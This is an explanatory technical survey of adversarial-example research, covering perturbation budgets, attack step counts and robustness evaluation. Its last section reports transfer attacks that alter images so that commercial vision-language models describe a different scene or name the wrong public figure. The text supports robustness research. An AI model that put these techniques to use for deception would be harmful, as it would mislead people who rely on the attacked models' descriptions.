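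One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a network might round its input to a few brightness levels before classifying it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose which way to change the pixel. A larger change can still move the pixel to the next level and cause an error.

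Measuring accuracy at large perturbations can help expose a weak attack, as happened with a CIFAR-10 defence called feature scattering. In Hameed and György's tests with a 20-step attack, its accuracy fell only 9 points, from 70.81% at 8/255 to 61.55% at 20/255, while the two networks in the table above lost 31 and 39 points over the same range. The curve was suspiciously flat largely because the attack was weak. When Hameed and György kept the 20 steps but changed the loss function that the attack maximised, accuracy dropped to 59.63% at 8/255 and 47.01% at 20/255. RobustBench lists the same defence at 36.64% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, about half the first estimate.

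In the same study, the elastic-net attack failed on some images against both of the adversarially trained networks in the table, even though it has no fixed budget and instead penalises a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 size of the change. Two other attacks without a pixel budget succeeded on every image, so adversarial examples existed for the images on which the elastic-net attack failed.

An attack that can change an image by any amount succeeds 100% of the time against every model if it works properly, so its success rate can't be used to tell a good defence from a bad one. Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the average or median distance between the original and adversarial images instead. An attack with a fixed budget needs enough steps for its success curve to be reliable, as the next section explains.

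### When the correct answer changes

When the constraint allows very large changes, an altered image may no longer show what the original showed. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most images unrecognisable.

Attacks can destroy or change what an image shows even at budgets well below that. Hameed and György examined some of the most distorted images from their attacks at 20/255 and found that many were either ruined or had turned into something else. Pictures of airplanes and deer now showed a frog, a dog and a bird. A network that labels the new frog "frog" is right, but the standard measure counts this as a successful attack. The 8.39% accuracy at that budget therefore makes the "free" network appear to be wrong more often than it was.

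The opposite mistake is also possible, when the content changes and the model keeps its old answer:

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image still shows the original class | Correct | Error, the usual adversarial example |
| Image now shows another class | Error, which the usual count misses | Correct if the new answer fits |

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to produce the error in the lower left of this table. They made small changes that turned one handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset into another and asked people to label the results. People saw the new digit, but the models kept the old label. The models included some of the best adversarially trained ones and some with certificates covering these changes. The certificates were mathematically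 sound, but they guaranteed only that the model's label would stay the same, even when the correct label had changed.

Tramèr and colleagues found that defending a model against ordinary adversarial examples made it worse on these label-changing ones. The two aims must conflict once the allowed change is large enough. If two images of different digits are a distance d apart, a model that labels the first correctly and keeps that label for every change up to size d will mislabel the second. The conflict already starts at d/2, because the image halfway between the two is then within the allowed change of both. The model cannot give that image both labels, so it cannot be correct and robust on both originals.

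Carlini and colleagues report that, for the median MNIST digit, the nearest image with a different label is less than 9 away in ℓ2. With an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, at least half the digits can therefore be changed into an image that a digit of another class can also be changed into. No training method can make a model both correct and fully robust on all of these digits.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that the data can make models too insensitive to changes in the image. A standard dataset may contain a feature that predicts the label well but takes a larger perturbation to change than the label does. For instance, if every 7 in a collection had slightly thicker strokes than every 1, a model could rely on thickness and still answer "7" after someone erased the top bar. Ordinary accuracy and robustness tests would not reveal this error, because the model could score perfectly on the test images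 and resist many attacks.

### Whether pixel norms measure similarity

A pixel norm can also give two changes the same size when one of them looks much worse. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image processing, compares the average brightness of two images, their contrast and how closely their patterns of light and dark match. In the form that Hameed and György use, for greyscale images x and y,

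SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂).

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance, which is high when both images are bright in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Identical images score 1.

Suppose an image has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. One attacker brightens every pixel by 10. Another raises half the pixels by 10 and lowers the other half by 10, in a pattern unrelated to the picture. Both perturbations have the same ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. But the brightened image has an SSIM of 0.995 and the noisy one has an SSIM of 0.72, because only the noise disturbs the image's structure.

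Hameed and György found a similar gap in real attacks. They altered a handwritten 3 with two attacks, and the two changes were nearly equal in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. The elastic-net attack produced an image with an SSIM of 0.39 that was almost unrecognisable. One of their own attacks, which keeps SSIM high while searching for a misclassification, produced an image with an SSIM of 0.58 that a person could read easily.

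Success still depends on how tight the constraint is when SSIM replaces the pixel norm. Against an adversarially trained MNIST network, Hameed and György's attacks succeeded on almost every digit with no minimum SSIM, and on somewhat more than 80% when the altered image had to score at least 0.8. SSIM has faults too, such as handling rotated or shifted images badly, although a person would hardly mind the difference. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György could see changes even in images that scored 0.95 or more.

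In a study reported in 2022, Xu and colleagues tested whether people could tell altered ImageNet photographs from the originals. The 252 participants judged 3,700 pairs, covering 37 attack settings. Each pair showed an original and its altered version for five seconds, and the participant had to pick the one that looked unreal. If people could not tell the difference, they would mistake the altered picture for the real one half the time.

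The study compared several kinds of attack, including a new one that limits changes inside a network rather than changes to pixels. Xu and colleagues recorded how strongly each of many internal units responds across the training images. They then let each unit's response move only a certain distance through its usual range. The resulting pixel changes can be large, but they tend to follow shapes and textures already in the photograph.

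One setting of this attack succeeded on 97% of the images against an adversarially trained ResNet152, with success defined as pushing the correct label out of the model's top five. The largest change to a pixel value was typically 0.22, or 56/255, far beyond any standard ℓ∞ budget, but people still took the altered picture for the real one 36% of the time. A conventional pixel attack had to be limited to a budget of about 5/255 to look about as natural, and at that budget it succeeded on 37% of the images. An attack that changed colours and textures succeeded on every image but fooled people only 4% of the time.

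An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would thus have ruled out many pictures that people found fairly convincing. The changes were still visible, since participants spotted the altered picture in almost two pairs out of three, and they might have done better with more than five seconds. Which attack makes the smaller change also depends on the norm. A milder setting of the new attack had about the same success rate as a pixel attack with a budget of about 10/255 (61% against 58%). The new attack's largest pixel change was nearly three times as big, but its ℓ2 size was less than half that of the pixel attack.

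Carlini and colleagues accept that limits on pixel norms match real threats poorly, but still defend them. A norm is exact, so two laboratories can test a claim under the same rule, and an attack that breaks the rule does not refute the claim. SSIM is also exact but harder to optimise. Hameed and György had to split it into two parts, and their method might still miss the best solution. Human judgement is slower and depends on who is looking and for how long.

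They also argue that a model which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, who has more options. The ordinary network with 0.0% accuracy at 8/255 is therefore unsafe by nearly any standard. They acknowledge that a model which passes the test may still be unsafe. For example, the ResNet152 in Xu and colleagues' study withstood the pixel attack at about 5/255 on 63% of the images, but withstood the attack on its internal features on only 3%.

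## What more optimisation steps do to success and to size

Most attacks on image classifiers build up their perturbation over a chosen number of steps. The effect of extra steps depends on whether the attack has a fixed budget, minimises distance or weighs size against error. Most of the attacks below are white-box, meaning the attacker can compute the model's gradients.

### How far a fixed number of steps can reach

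FGSM spends its whole budget in one step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many smaller steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size. As in FGSM, J is the loss and y is the correct label. Clip projects onto the budget and keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. Researchers call this method iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the same method with a random starting point.

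One step moves a pixel value by at most α. After T steps from the original image, no value can have moved further than αT, and the projection keeps it within ε. Therefore

largest possible realised size = min(ε, αT).

With a budget of 16/255, the limit works out as follows:

| Step size α | Steps T | αT | Largest possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 10 | 10/255 | 10/255 |
| 1.6/255 | 10 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
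| 1/255 | 20 | 20/255 | 16/255 |

The attack in the first row cannot use its whole budget. It would produce the same images with a budget of 12/255 or 40/255, because the projection would never change anything. A success curve measured with these settings would go flat at 10/255, even if larger perturbations could fool the network.

Kurakin and colleagues avoided this problem by increasing the number of steps with the budget. They used steps of 1/255 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) of them, with ε in units of 1/255. This gives 5 steps for a budget of 4/255, 10 for 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, slightly more than the attack needs to reach the limit. Another common choice is to set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so that all the steps together can change a pixel by at most the budget.

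The αT limit does not apply to PGD with a random start. If the perturbation to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image starts at a random point between −ε and ε, some of these perturbations almost certainly start close to −ε or ε, so the ℓ∞ size is nearly ε before the first gradient step.

An attack with enough steps to reach the edge of its budget may still leave part of that budget unused. In the earlier example of a pixel whose loss rises for the first 3/255 and then falls, FGSM overshot to 8/255. Iterative FGSM with steps of 1/255 climbs to about 3/255 and then moves back and forth around the peak. A pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign for enough steps.

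FGSM moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, which gives almost the largest ℓ2 size that an ℓ∞ budget allows. Kurakin and colleagues saw the effect of this when they attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. FGSM roughly halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about level up to 32/255 and approached zero only at 128/255, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48/255 and left the pictures recognisable, but larger budgets did not make it more successful.

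Until an attack reaches the edge of the allowed region, more steps enlarge the perturbation. In *Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation*, Xiao and Pun (2019) held the ℓ∞ budget at 10/255 and found that the cosine similarity between altered and original images fell as the number of steps grew. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of pixel values.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* that, with steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, the projection removed nothing until the eleventh step. The part it removed grew over later steps and then took on a fairly fixed shape. From then on, extra steps could no longer raise the largest pixel change, but they could still change which pixels rose, which fell and which stayed near their original values.

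### Momentum and transfer to other networks

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared one optimisation step with ten at a budget of 16/255. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly. For the results below, they optimised every perturbation on Inception v3 and then tested the same altered images on two other networks.

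| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (transfer) | ResNet-152 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Momentum method, ten steps | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

The first two attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, and FGSM reached it. The rise in success rate from 72.3% to 100% on Inception v3 therefore came from a better choice of direction, not a larger perturbation.

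Ten plain steps did worse than one on the other two networks. Transfer success fell gradually as Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each has small irregular regions of its own. An attack that closely follows one network's gradient can end up in such a region, where another network may still classify the image correctly.

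Their momentum method adds up gradients over the steps, so that one unusual gradient has less influence:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)/‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁,
xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁).

The division puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. The factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step. With μ = 0 the method is plain iterative FGSM. Transfer success peaked at around μ = 1, where all of the accumulated gradient carries over.

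Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value are +3, −1 and +2 over three steps. Iterative FGSM moves the value up, down and up, for a net change of one step. With μ = 1, the running totals are +3, +2 and +4, so the momentum method moves the value up three times. Momentum can thus produce a larger ℓ2 size under the same ℓ∞ budget. Dong and colleagues suggest that this larger size may help the images transfer, so it may account for part of the method's advantage.

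They also measured success at budgets from 1/255 to 40/255. Both iterative attacks soon reached 100% on Inception v3, while FGSM's success fell at large budgets because the network is not linear over such distances. Against ResNet-152, success grew roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for the one with momentum. But the iterative attacks used steps of 1/255 and took more of them as the budget grew, so their results at larger budgets reflect both a looser constraint and a longer search.

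Yin and colleagues later varied the budget and the number of steps separately. When they kept the number of steps at ten and raised the budget from 1/255 to 30/255, transfer success rose steadily, so loosening the constraint was enough to raise it. They then held the budget at 16/255 and raised the number of steps from 1 to 20. White-box success stayed near 100%, but transfer success declined, even with momentum.

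More steps can improve transfer. Xie and colleagues used an attack that combines momentum with random changes to the image before each gradient calculation. They kept the step size fixed as the number of steps increased, so extra steps added movement instead of dividing the same total into smaller pieces. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised success on three undefended networks by 6.9% on average across ten step sizes. On three defended networks, success rose at first and then fell with further steps. Xie and colleagues changed both the attack and the step rule, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

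### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed an attack that extends the distance formula for linear classifiers to deep networks. At each step, DeepFool treats the network as linear and estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the estimate for class k as

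|fₖ(x) − f₀(x)| ÷ ‖∇fₖ(x) − ∇f₀(x)‖₂,

where f₀ is the network's output for the original class. The attack moves straight to the nearest estimated boundary, recalculates and repeats. It stops as soon as the label changes.

For a linear classifier, DeepFool's first step lands exactly on the boundary, and the perturbation is as small as possible. In a deep network, its estimate of the distance to the boundary can be wrong. Suppose changing an image by δ in some direction leaves a margin of 6 − δ − δ². The margin reaches zero at δ = 2, so the true distance is 2. But at the original image the margin falls at a rate of only 1, so DeepFool estimates a distance of 6 and moves that far. The label has changed, so the attack stops with a perturbation three times as large as necessary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that DeepFool works well in practice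 but is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

DeepFool stops once the label changes, so allowing it more steps helps only on images whose label has not yet changed and doesn't shrink the perturbations that have already succeeded. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) shows that stopping early can leave perturbations larger than necessary. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.040, or about 10/255. Iterative FGSM, combined with a search for the smallest budget that worked on each image, found a median of 0.030, or about 8/255.

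The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) continues after its first success. It tightens its perturbation budget when the current image fools the network and loosens it otherwise. After each gradient step, it projects the perturbation onto the current budget. The attack can therefore use extra steps to search for a more effective direction, then use that direction to make the perturbation smaller.

Shirian and colleagues ran FMN on 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and counted a success if the perturbation's ℓ1 size was at most 4. Going from 100 to 500 steps brought the perturbation within this limit on about 20 more images, raising the success rate from 95.96% to 96.40%. This small gain suggests that 100 steps were enough for FMN to find most of the successful perturbations it could find.

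The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, rather than from the original picture. It needs no gradients, only the label that the model returns for each query. In Dong and colleagues' 2019 benchmark, untargeted runs of the attack started from an image of random pixel values. The attack then makes random moves along the decision boundary and towards the original picture, keeping only those that leave the image misclassified.

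The attack starts from an image that is already misclassified but far from the original. If the original is a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, an image of random pixel values lies at an ℓ2 distance of about √(3,072/12) = 16 from it. The benchmark used an ℓ2 budget of 1, so the attack has to cut the distance by a factor of about 16 to succeed within the constraint. Each reduction takes more queries, so a tighter constraint increases the number of queries needed and makes success less likely.

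### Weighing size against error

The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced combines the two aims in one sum. In its ℓ2 version, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·L(x + δ), where L(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Z denotes the logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities, and t is the class the attacker has chosen. L is positive while some other class scores higher than t. It reaches its minimum once t leads by κ, so increasing the lead further does not reduce L. The weight c applies to the error, so raising it favours success. Szegedy and colleagues applied c to the size of the perturbation instead, so raising it in their formula favours smaller perturbations.

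Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) writes the altered image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w instead. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives valid pixel values, and the attack needs no projection.

An example with a single input value shows how c and the number of steps interact. Suppose the chosen class starts 2 behind, the gap closes by 2 for each unit of δ, and κ = 0. The attack succeeds at δ = 1 and minimises δ² + c·max(2 − 2δ, 0). Ordinary gradient descent from δ = 0, moving by 0.1 times the gradient, gives these values of δ:

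| Step | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.82 |

With c = 0.5, δ settles at 0.5 and the attack fails however long it runs. With c = 1.5, extra steps enlarge the perturbation until the attack succeeds at the fifth step. With c = 10, the first step overshoots to 2, and the next three shrink the perturbation almost to the smallest size that succeeds. The fifth step shrinks it too far and the attack fails again, so the attacker should keep the smallest successful perturbation so far. If c is large enough, more steps can turn a failure into a success and then shrink the perturbation. With more steps, an attack on a real image also finds better directions in which to change the thousands of pixel values.

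Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it found larger perturbations than necessary. *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper on an attack built for a competition, recommends the smallest c that still succeeds. That value differs between images, so the attack usually finds it by binary search, repeatedly halving the range between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

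Each value of c needs a new optimisation. Ten values with 1,000 steps each would take 10,000 gradient calculations for one image, compared with ten for a typical run of iterative FGSM. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* notes that fixing c makes the attack faster. However, the attack then no longer searches for the best trade-off between success and size.

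The confidence setting κ determines how far the chosen class must lead for an attack to count as a success. With κ = 0, the attack can stop where the two classes are almost tied, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may then restore the original answer. In the example above, κ = 2 requires a lead of 2, which takes δ = 2 instead of 1. If the similarity constraint limits δ to 1.5, the attack succeeds with κ = 0 but fails with κ = 2. However, *CAAD 2018* says that high-confidence images often transfer better to other models.

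Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. They had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so a 100% success rate alone would prove little, but the paper's examples look close to the originals. High-confidence adversarial images made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. The earlier attacks had failed because their search was too weak to find the adversarial examples that existed.

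### Budget and attack strength as separate curves

The 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues tested 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet models, and plotted two curves for each pairing. One shows accuracy against the perturbation budget at a fixed number of steps or queries, and the other shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries at a fixed budget. The curves separate the effect of the budget from that of the steps, which increased together in the 2017 sweep.

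For the budget curves, iterative FGSM took 20 steps of 0.15ε each. The steps add up to 3ε, so the αT limit never held the attack back. The budget for the CIFAR-10 strength curves was 8/255 under ℓ∞. At that budget, one step and 20 steps left the following accuracies over all test images:

| CIFAR-10 model | No attack | FGSM, 1 step | Iterative FGSM, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
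| ADP, an ensemble of three networks | 94.1% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| PGD-AT, adversarially trained | 87.3% | 56.0% | 48.3% |
| TRADES, adversarially trained | 84.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% |

The ensemble and PGD-AT looked equally robust against FGSM, which takes one step, but after 20 steps PGD-AT kept four times as much accuracy. FGSM had missed adversarial examples within the same budget for many of the images that the ensemble classified correctly. The two adversarially trained networks lost far less accuracy when the attack took more steps.

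The ranking of defences also changed with the perturbation budget. TRADES was more accurate than PGD-AT under white-box attack at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues therefore advise against comparing defences at a single budget or a single number of steps.

They also call a defence more resistant if its accuracy takes 100 steps to reach zero instead of 10. That is useful to know when an attacker pays for each query. But both defences would still have zero accuracy against an attacker who runs all 100 steps, so the strength curve measures how many steps an attack needs, and only its level after many steps is a good guide to robustness.

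Attacks that don't use gradients need many more queries to the model. NATTACK, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced PGD-AT's accuracy to 48.6% at 8/255 with a limit of 20,000 queries per image, while 20 gradient steps reduced it to 48.3%.

### Adding a cap to a fixed total

In an October 2026 study of ℓ1 attacks, Shirian and colleagues showed that more steps cannot make up for applying the constraint at the wrong time. As in the experiment described earlier, they fixed the ℓ1 budget and capped the change to any single pixel value. For example, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attack must change at least 64 values to use its whole budget.

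Three attacks were tested on six ordinary networks, giving 18 combinations. For each combination, the cap chosen on changes to pixel values was the tightest that kept at least 95% of the success rate without a cap. These caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. The median share of success retained was 97%, partly because the selection rule required at least 95%. The more informative result is that the median size of the largest change to a pixel value typically fell by about 80%, so most of the attacks' success did not depend on large changes to a few values.

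The perturbations had spread out as well as shrunk. On CIFAR-10, Shirian and colleagues compared capped and uncapped perturbations with the same realised ℓ1 size. With the cap, the median largest change was 16/255 instead of 78/255, and the effective number of changed values, a measure that gives little weight to tiny changes, was 90 instead of 37.

The results differed for two networks adversarially trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adapts its step size, could not keep 95% of its success against them under any of the caps tested. This fits their training, which prepared them for small changes to many pixels but not for large changes to a few.

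The timing of the cap made an enormous difference. Shirian and colleagues compared attacks that applied a cap of 16/255 at every step with attacks that ran without it and cut off the excess at the end. Both sets of final images obeyed the same constraint. The success rates are shares of 4,750 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | Cap applied afterwards | Cap applied at every step |
|---|---|---|
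| APGD | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN | 3.83% | 91.94% |

Suppose an attack changes ten pixel values by 0.4 each, for a total of 4. Capping each change at 16/255, or about 0.063, afterwards reduces the total to 0.63, a loss of 84%. An attack that applies the cap at every step can move the lost part to other pixel values.

FMN lost 88 percentage points, almost twice as many as APGD. This is probably because FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its images end up just across the decision boundary and almost any cut to the perturbation moves them back. APGD tries to make the error as large as it can within the budget, which leaves some of its images far enough across the boundary to remain adversarial after the cut.

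### Why a tighter cap sometimes gave more successes

In a few cases, the success rate rose when the cap was tighter, as in the earlier example, where it was 63.50% without a cap and 78.75% with one. The uncapped attack had missed solutions that were available to it.

One possible explanation comes from the linear classifier, where the best ℓ1 attack puts the whole change on a single value. In a deep network, the gradient used to choose that value may no longer be accurate after a large change, and the attack then needs more steps to move the perturbation elsewhere. A cap spreads the change over many values from the start, and because each value changes only a little, the gradient stays more accurate. Shirian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

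In the test on 700 photographs described in the first section, five runs per image instead of one halved the capped attack's lead. Running a different attack, FMN, for more steps did not close the gap. With 500 steps, it succeeded on 90.29% of the same photographs without a cap and 95.00% with a cap of 64/255. An attack can succeed less often without a cap because its search is finite, but these tests do not show how much more searching would remove the gap, or whether any amount would for these attacks.

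Any success under the cap also satisfies the looser constraint, so counting it there too corrects part of the error. After five APGD runs, the attack had succeeded on 643 of the 700 photographs both with and without the cap, on 18 only with it, and on 4 only without it. That makes 665 successes, so the true success rate without a cap is at least 95.0%, compared with the 92.43% measured for the uncapped attack alone.

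## Altered images shown to commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image. Its image encoder turns patches of the image into embeddings, which a language model uses to write the answer. An attacker who can shift these embeddings can make the model describe a different picture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their models' encoders, so attackers usually optimise the image on public encoders and rely on the attack transferring to the commercial model.

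### How the attack reaches a closed model

The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and captions so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. The attacker chooses a source image that people will see, such as a dog, and a target image that the model should describe, such as a ship. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, look for the altered image x′ that maximises

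Σ cos(f(x′), f(target)), subject to ‖x′ − source‖∞ ≤ ε.

The sum runs over several public encoders f, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. The attacker uses projected gradient descent and randomly changes the image before each gradient calculation so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view. The attacker then gives the finished image to the closed model with an ordinary request, such as "Describe this image."

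The attack transfers if the closed model's encoder responds to visual features similar to CLIP's. To illustrate this, Zhang and colleagues started with random pixel values and adjusted them to match the embedding of a sentence about a public figure smoking. The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and legible pieces of the sentence. They suggest that such perturbations carry features of the target itself, which would explain why the attack transfers.

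### Why a mismatch calls for a larger budget

The linear classifier shows what a mismatch costs. The best ℓ∞ attack follows the signs of its weights, but a transfer attacker has only the surrogate's signs. Suppose the target's weights all have the same size and the surrogate's signs match them for a share p of the inputs. The matching changes push the score the intended way and the others push it back, so the score moves by

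ε‖w‖₁ × (2p − 1).

If 60% of the signs match, the attack has a fifth of the white-box effect, so an input that a white-box attack can flip with a budget of 4/255 needs a budget of 20/255. At 50% agreement, using the surrogate is no better than choosing signs at random.

Using several surrogates reduces the required budget. If three surrogates each match 60% of the target's signs and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote matches 64.8%, which lowers the budget from 5 to 3.4 times the white-box budget. Real encoders aren't linear and their mistakes aren't independent, so these factors only illustrate the effect.

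Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, measured the cost of a mismatch on LLaVA, an open model that uses a version of CLIP called ViT-L/14 as its encoder. Their attack was untargeted, and it succeeded if another model judged that LLaVA's new description no longer fitted the original image. They kept the budget at 8/255 and changed the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Success on LLaVA |
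|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LLaVA's own encoder | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% |
| SigLIP, another image-and-text encoder | 34.2% |
| DINOv2-B, a different type of image encoder | 19.6% |

This budget is an average over the image. The attack allows larger changes in regions that match a caption of the picture and smaller ones elsewhere, so some pixel values can change by more than 8/255.

Even when an attack uses the right encoder, the image regions that matter most to that encoder may not be the ones that matter most to the whole model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared the fifth of image patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the fifth that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14. Patches in both sets made up 11.2% of all the patches in the two sets combined, and two random selections of that size would give about 11%. An attack that targets the encoder's most important regions may therefore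 put much of its allowed change where it hardly affects the model's answer.

Better surrogates can help more than a larger budget. With one surrogate, the same attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 16.6% of images at 8/255 and on at most about 20% at 16/255. With three CLIP encoders and random input changes, it succeeded on 80.0%.

### Success at different budgets

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, an influential attack on commercial models. It uses three CLIP encoders and runs for 300 steps. Each step takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target.

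To judge success, Li and colleagues had the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target image. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The results on 100 images were:

| Attacked model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |

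The success rate against GPT-4o rose most between perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, while nearly every attack on Claude 3.5 failed until the limit reached 16/255. The choice of surrogate models explains part of the difference. In a separate test, leaving the encoder ViT-B/32 out of the surrogates cut the success rate from 26% to 3% against Claude, but only from 95% to 91% against GPT-4o.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a stronger attack, FRA-Attack. (MLLMs, or multimodal large language models, include vision-language models.) FRA-Attack uses the same three surrogates, but also matches details that differ from patch to patch and weakens the finest patterns in the gradient.

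Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of judging but set a stricter threshold of 0.5. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a rating between 0.3 and 0.5 meant that the descriptions were related, and one between 0.5 and 0.7 meant that they had the same subject but differed in perspective or detail.

The budget and the number of steps were varied separately. Each figure below is an average over 300 attempts, with 100 image pairs tested on each of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

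| Budget, with 300 steps | Success | Steps, with a budget of 16/255 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | 50 | 29.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 300 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 500 | 62.3% |

The budget results follow an S-shaped curve, like the worked linear example. The success rate rises by about 6 percentage points for each additional 1/255 of budget between 4/255 and 8/255, by 4 points between 8/255 and 16/255, and by just over 1 point above 16/255. Halving the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 prevents about half of the successes, and halving it again to 4/255 prevents six in seven of the rest.

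Success rates differed widely between models. At 16/255 and 300 steps, the attack succeeded on 43% of the pairs against GPT-5.4, 55% against Gemini 3 Flash and 82% against Claude Opus 4.6. Letting the models reason before they answered made little difference. On the full set of 1,000 pairs, success went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before the reasoning starts.

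How closely the descriptions must match also matters. The same 1,000 altered images gave very different success rates as the threshold rose:

| Required similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

M-Attack's 95% success rate on GPT-4o therefore can't be compared directly with FRA-Attack's 60%. On a larger set of 1,000 images, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time at a threshold of 0.3 and 61.4% at 0.5.

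Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on the budget for a different attack goal. They altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to match each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. An attack succeeded if the model named the intended person. At 4/255, the success rate was near zero on all four models tested. At 8/255 and 15,000 steps, it ranged from 22.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro to 54.4% on Grok 4.2. It was substantially higher at 16/255.

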